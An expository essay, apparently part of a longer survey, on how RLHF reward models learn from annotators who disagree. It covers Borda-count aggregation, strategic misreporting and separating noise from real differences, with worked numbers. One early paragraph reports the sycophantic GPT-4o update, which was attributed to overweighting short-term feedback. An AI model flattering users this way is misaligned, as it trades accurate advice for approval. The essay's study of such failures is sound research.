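To test the effect of length, researchers could compare an answer with two longer versions, one padded with repetition and one with added relevant detail. If people prefer the padded version to the original, they are rewarding length itself. If they prefer only the detailed version, the extra words are probably useful. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* saw rewritten answers that could have contained both padding and detail, so their choices don't show whether they were rewarding length itself.

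To test why annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one, researchers could show them the correct facts and ask them to choose again. Annotators who switch to the correcting answer had been mistaken about the facts, while those who still pick the agreeing answer may value reassurance more than correction, which is harder to dismiss as an error. A new choice would be better evidence than an explanation of the old one, since the choice-blindness experiment showed that people readily justify answers they never picked.

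An answer's later effects matter too. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A trial could follow users for weeks and check whether they still approved of the advice and whether it had helped them. Medicine already has a separate measure of quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with ratings of safety-critical qualities. People might sincerely prefer longer answers, but a designer who wanted their choices to identify safe answers would still have to correct for that preference.

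## What does one reward function learn from annotators who disagree?

A bias that all annotators share moves the learned reward in one direction. When annotators want different things, the reward model still gives each answer a single score, so that score is a compromise between their preferences. Designers seldom choose the compromise, because it follows from how the algorithm fits the scores.

### How often annotators agree

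In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained every annotator's individual judgments for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose publishers had previously released only combined labels. They counted a pair of chatbot answers as diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this standard, annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly favoured one answer while others strongly favoured the other on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

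Other recent projects report agreement in different ways. *SocialArena* (2026) tests the social intelligence of language models, *TaP* (2025) generates preference data automatically, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains reward models, and *Omni-Reward* (2025) gives annotators a written criterion for each comparison.

| Dataset or project | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Four annotators' choices between two answers | Kappa of 0.27 |
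| HelpSteer2 | Preferences implied by three to five annotators' scores | Kappa of 0.39 |
| *SocialArena* | Three annotators' choices among four labels | All three agree on 39% of items, two on 53%, none on 8% |
| *TaP* | Different people's preferences | Nearly 80% |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | New human labels and the original human labels | 76–81% |
| *Omni-Reward* | PhD students' preferences under a written criterion | Alpha of 0.70 |

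Kappa and alpha are both 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The *SocialArena* figures imply that two annotators picked at random agree 57% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone guessed. Written criteria may explain some of the high agreement in *Omni-Reward*, but the researchers also discarded 15% of the samples because annotators could not reach a consensus. If they did this before calculating alpha, it would have raised alpha.

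Annotators who agree 60 to 80% of the time don't necessarily have different values. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two annotators with the same reward function agree no more often than one person agrees with themselves when answering the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time.

### What they disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

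| Apparent cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other starts acting like one | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Different headings and lists in a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
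| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically punishing a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two replies to a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A mathematical mistake that some annotators may have missed | 14% | 24% |

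Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators as a group tend to favour longer answers, but individuals differ in how much detail they want. A reward model trained only on the pooled choices learns a moderate bonus for length, which is too small for some people and has the wrong sign for others.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. The evidence is suggestive, because they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so a disagreement caused by a careless click can be mistaken for one about length. Three of the researchers also classified 50 further pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. With samples this small, many of the shares could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low.

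### Differences between and within groups

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four answers to each. For most prompts, the researchers prepared answers that expressed different values. Some sets contrasted religion and tradition with reason and social change, and others contrasted economic and physical security with personal autonomy.

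In every country, the distribution of scores peaked near the middle, but many people clearly favoured one side or the other, in every combination of the two dimensions. So knowing an annotator's country would leave a lot of disagreement unexplained. Answers in English from 21 language models nearly all fell on the side of reason and autonomy, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

This uniformity affects what RLHF can learn, because annotators can disagree only about differences between the options. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model, the set included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. A grieving person who would like religious comfort can't show that preference by choosing between two secular answers. Agreement rates from ordinary preference datasets may therefore make people look more alike than they are.

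Groups also differ in what they consider unsafe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple rule to each annotator's labels, using the presence or absence of 483 concepts such as ammunition. In DICES, a dataset of human safety ratings, they found that demographic groups systematically prioritised different safety concerns. They validated the method on labels from language models, where it was more than 80% accurate, so its results for human annotators are less certain.

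Some apparent disagreement arises because comparisons force people to reject an answer they would have accepted. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable. Three people judged the same three answers to each prompt. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. For example, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence could have two good answers, because Malaya became independent in 1957 but joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

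The result mainly shows that people found most answers acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues attribute the result to differences in culture, history and region, but the participants' written reasons are better evidence of cultural differences. A label that records only a winner omits both those reasons and the fact that several answers were acceptable.

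### One principle, several readings

Clear instructions might reduce disagreement, but annotators still have to decide how to apply them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot why they feel tired and can't concentrate. Three annotators may agree that the chatbot should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid causing anxiety, but still choose different answers because they rank these principles differently.

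The researchers tested 21 such principles on two safety datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, using GPT-4o to decide which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of pairs. When principles conflicted in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, human labels usually matched the ones against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and seldom the ones about being helpful or protecting free speech. No principle matched the human labels in every conflict.

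Even when at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, people chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The principles came from another project, so they weren't the annotators' instructions. Anthropic had largely let its annotators use their own ideas of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o could also have misjudged some of the pairs.

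The study also treats all the annotators of a dataset as one person, so it can't show how two individuals interpret the same principle. It does show that priorities can depend on what annotators are asked. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for general preference and for safety, and the two sets of labels imply opposite priorities for 32% of pairs of principles.

Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language", which doesn't make clear whether quoting such language to teach people about it is allowed. Clarifying the rule would settle that, but writing the clarification would require a value judgement. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes every comparison as a small act of interpretation, in which the annotator decides which principles apply and which takes priority. More detailed rules have limits too. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed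 Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that human annotators struggled with detailed definitions and relied on intuition instead.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator received, the day of the week and random fluctuations in judgement.

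In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful one in the other. The researchers trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Training on both parts produced a compromise that nobody had chosen. The combined model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one in 25.1% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness.

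Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of compromise follows a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against the other options. If the data is unlimited, the designer samples all pairs equally often, and the reward model can give any score to any option, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the options in the order of their Borda counts.

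The proof depends on a property of the loss. At its minimum, the total number of wins that the formula predicts for each option equals the total in the data:

sum over b of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = sum over b of P(a chosen over b)

A higher reward for option a increases every term on the left, so the option with more wins must have the higher reward. The researchers also add a small penalty on large rewards, which ensures that a solution exists without changing the order.

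Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each annotator always chooses the answer they rank higher.

| | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Total | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

Sixty percent of people prefer A to B, but B gets the higher reward because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted formula predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% do. More data wouldn't help, because no single set of rewards can reproduce all three percentages.

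If the designer leaves C out of the dataset, annotators compare only A and B. A wins 60% of the time and gets a reward 0.41 higher than B's, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed. If the designer includes C and picks both answers in each comparison independently at random, B gets the highest reward when C makes up more than a fifth of the answers, and A does when C makes up less. A system trained on this data could learn to give A or B depending on how often an earlier model produced C, even though C is nobody's first choice.

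In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) used Pew Research Center opinion surveys to see how common such reversals might be. They estimated how much different groups valued each answer to 1,519 questions, then calculated the Borda counts for different mixes of options. Changing the mix changed the order on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136 (9%). For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough to change the order. But respondents had picked one option from a list, so the researchers had to infer the pairwise choices from a formula.

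### Borda count, average reward and majority rule

Whether B is the wrong answer depends on how the designer wants to combine people's preferences. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning a majority prefers it to each alternative. But A is the last choice of 40% of people, while B is nobody's last choice.

Either A or B can have the higher average reward, depending on how much annotators value each answer. If everyone values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0, the averages are 1.2 for A and 1.4 for B, the same as their Borda counts. If A's supporters instead value A at 10, its average rises to 6, well above B's. The choices in the table would be the same in both cases.

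The Borda count can therefore give too little weight to a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, is slightly annoying to most users and very valuable to a few. Suppose it is worth −1 to 80% of users and 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 1.2, but only 20% of users would choose an answer that includes it. With Bradley–Terry noise in users' choices, 42% would choose that answer, so the reward model would still learn to leave the information out.

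Noisy choices carry some information about how strongly people feel, but the logistic curve flattens at the extremes, so a preference of strength 10 counts hardly more than one of strength 5. This limits the influence of a small group with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that this limit can be an advantage, since deferring to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

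Disagreement doesn't always change the order. The researchers prove that Borda count and average reward rank the options identically if people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each, apart from some unusual distributions. The two rankings can differ when some options divide people more than others, as the Pell Grant information does. They can differ even when most people prefer the option with the higher average reward in every pair.

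Borda count can also favour an option that nobody likes very much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, yet medium summaries have the highest Borda count. But medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons with each alternative, so their learned reward would be only about 0.01 higher. Training would hardly favour them unless it optimised the reward very strongly.

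### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably rank options by average reward from anonymous choices if there are at least two options, two types of people, and a continuous preference model such as Bradley–Terry. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version of this result for people who always choose the option they prefer.

Two populations can give identical data while having opposite average preferences:

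| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Everyone favours A by 0.41 | 82% favour A by 1, and 18% favour B by 10 |
| Share of choices for A | 60% | 60% |
| Average reward | A is higher by 0.41 | B is higher by 0.98 |
| Chance that one person picks A twice | 36% | 44% |

With one anonymous answer per person, even unlimited data can't distinguish the two populations. Recording who gave each answer would help. As the last row shows, people in the second population repeat their answers more often, because some of them hardly ever choose A. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much preferences vary, which allows an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation.

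An exact method needs more information. If every type of person labels every pair, an algorithm can learn the best policy for the average reward by using only the pairs on which all the types agree. The researchers prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the system directly on the labels, in the general form they consider, must discard the pairs with disagreement to reach the right answer. Learning a separate reward function for each type avoids discarding those pairs, but it requires training and storing more models.

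Averaging the fitted rewards gives a careful annotator more influence than a careless one with the same values, because choices alone can't distinguish a stronger preference from a lower temperature. Shirali and colleagues regard average reward as the natural goal but accept that how much weight to give each person is a social and policy question.

### The incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get an outcome they prefer by lying about their preferences. In the example with three answers, honest choices put B on top. If the 60% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, the Borda counts become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, so A wins. Just over a third of that 60% would need to lie for A to win.

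The other 40% could respond by pretending to prefer C to B as well. C would then win with a count of 1.4, although everyone actually prefers B to C.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no annotator can expect to get a system they like better by misrepresenting their preferences. A weaker definition allows a small gain. The proposed method estimates each annotator's preferences and combines the estimates with a median, which limits the effect of exaggeration.

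The incentive depends on how the system uses the reward. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that chooses between two answers with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, instead of always choosing the one with the higher reward. The paper assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and that the system meets the same mix of questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, the system on average serves each person as well as if it picked a random annotator for each question and copied their choice.

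If annotators choose without noise, they have no reason to lie to such a system, because a false answer can only make it copy a choice they like less. If their choices are noisy, an annotator can gain by exaggerating. For example, someone who would normally choose A 73% of the time can pull the system further towards A by choosing it every time. Stronger optimisation also brings back the problem with the Borda count, because the system then concentrates on the highest-scoring answer.

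These results concern incentives and don't show how often annotators lie. A contractor who sees a few random comparisons has little influence and may not care about the outcome, while an organised group rating a public chatbot could have more influence and care more. In ultimatum-game experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people gave up a little money to influence what an AI learned, although they seemed to be promoting fairness rather than concealing their preferences.

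### Why standard training can still work

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. They note that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They prove that if every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, standard training gives the highest reward to any answer that wins all its comparisons. This is because such an answer has the most wins possible and therefore the highest Borda count.

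This guarantee applies to the recorded labels, not to the population they came from. Suppose a different random person labels each of the three pairs in the earlier example. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same reward. A, the population's Condorcet winner, is therefore less likely than B to come first.

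If one person labels all three pairs, A comes first 60% of the time, which is the chance that this person is one of A's supporters. A real reward model also pools evidence from similar prompts, where other people may have made the opposite choice. It would then be fitting proportions again, as in the Borda result. Xiao and colleagues call the success of standard training under their assumption largely incidental, because it results from developers' reluctance to pay for more labels.

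For datasets with several labels per pair, they recommend training only on the majority's choice. The fitted rewards then rank each answer by how many others it beats by majority vote, known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats two answers, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first whether or not C is included.

Majority labels make the winner more predictable but don't show how close the vote was. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a random panel of five will have a majority for A 68% of the time. Training on many such majority labels would nearly double the learned reward gap between A and B, from 0.41 to 0.77. In experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a reward model trained on majority labels for MultiPref gave its favoured answer a 66% chance of winning even on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every label reduced this to 58%. But with either kind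 of training, the model's preference was about as clear on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

Even the best way of combining preferences serves some people badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from four datasets of human choices. In the two about allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, people mostly differed in how strongly they held their preferences, so a single reward function could suit nearly everyone. In the other two, about trolley problems and chatbot answers, people disagreed about which outcomes were better. The researchers calculated how well standard RLHF, a system that copied random annotators, and one that maximised average reward would serve each of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Under all three, some people would have been better off with answers chosen at random.

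## Can the data show whether disagreement is error or a real difference?

Suppose half of a group of annotators choose answer A and the other half choose B. The two halves may hold firm and opposite views, in which case the designer could train a separate system for each. Everyone may instead be torn and form a preference that could go either way each time, so averaging more answers would be enough. Or the annotators may have no preference and have picked at random because the website made them choose, in which case the designer should leave the pair out or ask a different question.

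| Explanation of the 50:50 split | Two people disagree | One person contradicts their own earlier answer | People decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone is torn | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

RLHF datasets usually contain the information in the first column of figures and nothing from the other two.

### One forced choice per person

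Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much such data leaves open. They describe each pair of answers by three quantities:

- The overall direction, μ, is the share of choices for A minus the share for B. It runs from −1 to 1.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance across people of each person's own long-run direction. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendency and 1 if the group splits evenly into two firm camps.
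- Missing preference, α, is the share of occasions on which a person has no preference between the two answers.

They assume that someone with no preference tosses a fair coin when forced to choose. Anonymous forced choices then determine only μ. The data are consistent with any α up to 1 − |μ| and any τ up to 1 − α − μ².

If 70% of choices go to A, for example, μ is 0.4, but different groups of people could produce that result. Everyone might be alike and choose A 70% of the time, which makes τ 0. Or 70% of people might always want A and 30% always want B, which makes τ 0.84. Or 40% might always want A while the other 60% have no view and toss a coin, in which case nobody prefers B. More labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of 70% more precise. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any method for telling two such groups apart from anonymous choices must be wrong at least half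 the time for one of them.

### Asking the same person again

Repeated questions recover τ. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and multiply two answers together. The product is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't, so its average is 1 minus twice the rate of disagreement. For two different people, the average product is μ². For one person asked twice, it is the average of that person's own direction squared, which across the group comes to μ² + τ. Subtracting one from the other gives

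τ = 2 × (disagreement between different people − disagreement of people with themselves)

If different annotators disagree on 36% of pairs, and people contradict their own earlier answers on 20%, persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.36 − 0.20) = 0.32. Of the 36 points of disagreement, 16 would recur if the same people answered again. The formula works for a single pair or for averages over a dataset, as long as both rates come from the same pairs and the same kind of annotator. Self-agreement rates from one study therefore can't be combined with rates of agreement between people in another study.

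A τ of 0.32 does not reveal how many people hold the minority view. Both of these groups fit the figures:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up | 84% favour A and 16% favour B, and all choose their favourite 89% of the time | 56% always choose A, 4% always choose B, and 40% toss a coin |
| Choices for A | 76% | 76% |
| Different people disagree | 36% | 36% |
| People contradict themselves | 20% | 20% |
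| People who favour B | 16% | 4% |

In Group 2, much of the "persistent disagreement" is between people who want A and people who don't care. Asking everyone a third time would help in principle, because about 11% of Group 1 and 9% of Group 2 would choose B all three times. But detecting that difference would take many hundreds of people per pair. Letting people decline to choose is easier. If the coin-tossers in Group 2 have no preference, 40% of its members would decline and nobody in Group 1 would.

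| What the designer collects | Overall direction | Persistent disagreement | Missing preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forced choice per person | Yes | No | No |
| Forced choices, some repeated by the same person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choices with an option to decline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both repeats and an option to decline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Telling error from a real difference on a single pair can take a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a designer who had to decide whether to average, personalise or ask again. The designer had 512 anonymous labels for each pair, up to 64 repeats, and up to 64 answers given with the option to decline, and reliably made the right decision only when all three kinds of data were combined. To guarantee the right decision on a single pair with 95% confidence, their formal bound requires about 9,000 repeats and 36,000 anonymous labels in the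 simulated cases. The bound is conservative, but real datasets often have between one and five labels per pair.

Estimating an average over many pairs is practical. With 1,000 repeated questions and 1,000 pairs each answered by two people, the estimate of 0.32 would have a margin of error of about 0.08. A designer could calculate the average separately for medical questions or jokes to find the subjects on which people really differ. It is best to compare different people's answers directly, because estimating μ from a handful of labels and squaring it makes τ too low, by 0.2 on an evenly split pair with five labels.

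### When repeated answers mislead

The formula assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, apart from what their settled tendencies explain. This assumption fails when people remember their first answer. Suppose everyone has the same 76% chance of choosing A, so there is no persistent disagreement. Different people will still disagree 36% of the time. If people remember and repeat 44% of their earlier answers, they will contradict themselves on only 20% of pairs, and the formula will give 0.32 when the true value is 0.

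A longer delay between repeated questions makes people less likely to remember their earlier answers, but it gives them time to change their minds, and the formula counts a sincere change of mind as noise. With a short delay, a mood that lasts all afternoon looks like a stable trait. The best way to tell these effects apart is to repeat questions both within a session and across sessions, as one of the kidney-allocation studies did.

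Carelessness makes real differences look smaller. If everyone gives a random answer 20% of the time, two equal camps with firm and opposite views produce a τ of 0.64 instead of 1.

The more basic problem is that a stable difference may not be a difference in values. Someone who misunderstood the instructions on the first day will probably misunderstand them the same way on the second, and someone who always picks the longer answer without reading will do so again. Saravanan and colleagues accept this, and note that τ can reflect different marking standards or readings of the task. A bias that everyone shares shifts the overall direction but does not affect τ. Repeats therefore separate stable differences from unstable ones, which is only part of separating real differences from error.

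It is also doubtful that people with no preference choose each answer equally often. Suppose 30% of people firmly want A, 30% firmly want B, and the remaining 40% have no preference but pick A because it is longer. A wins 70% of the choices, although the people who care are evenly divided. An option to decline would reveal this if people used it as the theory assumes. But some people with a weak preference may decline to save effort, and some with no preference may answer anyway. Even a truthful refusal is ambiguous, since the person may think the answers are equally good, find them impossible to compare, or object to the question. Tests of the theory so far use only synthetic data, so they can't show how real annotators would behave.

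### Why two options can hide opposite types

Repeats require the same person to answer more than once. If each person answers only one question, whether the data can separate error from a real difference depends largely on how many options the question has. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a group in which half the people have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. One half likes each option as much as the other half dislikes it, so every possible pair splits 50:50. Asking about more pairs, or more varied ones, would not distinguish this group from one that guesses.

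Choices among three options can show whether annotators disagree because of error or because their preferences really differ. Suppose half the annotators assign a reward of 2 to a formal answer, 0 to a neutral one and −2 to a casual one, while the other half swap the rewards for the formal and casual answers.

| Question | Opposite tastes | Everyone guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or neutral? | 50% formal | 50% formal |
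| Formal or casual? | 50% formal | 50% formal |
| Which of the three is best? | 44% formal, 12% neutral, 44% casual | 33% each |

Few people in the divided group pick the neutral answer, because nearly everyone likes one of the others better. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice from each of enough people can recover the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary enough, that people's tastes are unrelated to which options they see, and that their choices follow the multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry formula. Many varied pairwise choices from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has many.

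However, if each person chooses only once, the designer cannot tell whether the tastes belong to different people, even with three options. The figures in the table would be the same if everyone wanted formality on half their days and casualness on the rest. The designer would learn that there are two ways of judging the answers, but would need repeated choices from the same people to find out whether personalising the system makes sense.

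Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each make one choice between phrases describing character. The researchers' method sorted the choices into types and trained a model for each type.

| Training data | Accuracy for one opposite | Accuracy for the other | Accuracy for the third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
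| Choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| A large dataset with the types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Using choices among three options helped with the opposite types, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the models that were given the types remained. A choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two, so some of the improvement might have appeared even without opposite types.

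### Spread, noise and strength of preference

Some reward models try to record disagreement by giving each answer a spread as well as an average reward. In the version based on Thurstone's theory, the probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is

Φ[(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)]

where r is an answer's average reward, s is its spread, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every r and every s by 10 changes none of these probabilities. For ranking the answers to a prompt, this is harmless. But annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so the multiplier could be different for each prompt, and a larger spread on one than on another would not mean that people disagree about it more.

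The remedy is to also ask people about each answer on its own. Suppose they judge whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is at least good, and the designer sets these thresholds at 0 and 1. The percentage who say yes to each question gives the distance between the answer's average value and that threshold, measured in units of spread. These two distances are enough to solve for the average and the spread.

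| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| At least acceptable | 84% | 69% |
| At least good | 50% | 50% |
| Average reward | 1 | 1 |
| Spread | 1 | 2 |

People would choose each of these answers half the time in a comparison, but opinions of Y vary twice as much. Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds are always enough in this model. This assumes that everyone means the same thing by "good". If some judges were stricter than others, that difference would look like disagreement about the answer. Preference datasets often lack human threshold labels, so Fang and colleagues' experiments used labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. The spread of opinions also combines differences between people with changes of mind within one person, so it can't show which one the designer faces.

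Economists who study consumer choice face the temperature problem too, but they call the consistency of a person's choices "scale". In their standard models, scale multiplies the weight the person gives to every feature. Suppose one annotator's choices imply a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on warmth, while another's imply 1 and 0.5. The second may care half as much about both, or may care just as much and choose less consistently. Repeating the questions would not help, because the second annotator would contradict themselves more often under either explanation. A third annotator with weights of 1 and 2 must have different tastes, because a change of scale can't alter the ratio between the weights.

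Several economists have tried to estimate how much of the variation between people is scale and how much is taste, but Hess and Rose call these attempts misguided in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* If scale varies, people who put a high weight on one feature will tend to put high weights on the others, but correlated tastes can produce the same pattern. Models meant to separate the two can fit the data better, but Hess and Rose attribute this to the models' more flexible assumptions about how weights vary across people. *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* (Hess and Train, 2017) similarly finds that a general model of varying weights already allows for differences in scale, along with every other source of correlation.

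This argument applies to variation that the analyst can't link to anything else. Hess and Rose do not object to models that tie scale to something measured, such as the circumstances of the choice, and they think other measurements of the same person could separate scale from taste. Response time is one candidate for such a measurement, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists two recent papers that use it to estimate preferences. But a quick answer may come from a strong preference or from carelessness, and speed was a poor guide to quality among the students who labelled Setswana tweets.

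### Values and irrationality

All these methods assume some link between what people value and what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without assuming such a link. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and wants to work out both parts.

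The data can't show whether disagreement is error or a real difference, because any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, the process that turns rewards into choices. An annotator who picks the more accurate answer 88% of the time may value accuracy and usually choose what they value, or may value inaccuracy and usually choose the opposite of what they value. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the second explanation reverses the sign of every reward and makes the temperature negative, which leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Whatever a system does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would put the system's loss at half the maximum or more.

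The natural response is that the second explanation is silly, and that a learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this isn't enough. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the explanation. Three absurd explanations come out among the shortest:

- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it.
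- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always does what they hate most.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain hardly anything more. A sensible explanation would also have to specify every bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, and it is less well supported than the rest of the argument. Human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated account of values and biases could still be the shortest way to generate it. The same reasoning would also seem to count against physics, since a bare list of everything that happens is an alternative to any account in terms of laws and starting conditions. But these objections do not apply to the reversed reward. Its program needs little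 more than two extra minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can hardly distinguish what someone wants from the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share such assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational. RLHF already assumes that annotators choose the better answer more often than the worse one. This rules out the reversed reward, but it doesn't settle whether a consistent preference for longer answers is a value or a mistake, since either would produce the same choices.

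### Adding assumptions about bias

One option is to specify particular biases in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who may have false beliefs and who give too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone with the second bias might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one example, a person looking for somewhere to eat ends up at a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The paper's model allows for temptation on the way to the café, and gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

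That is only slightly above even odds, and it depends on the researchers' assumptions. The probability rises if they start by assuming that very random behaviour is less likely. They also asked 120 people to explain similar journeys, and the explanations people rated highest involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. These people had already seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. Their agreement with the model shows that its assumptions are natural but can't confirm that they are true.

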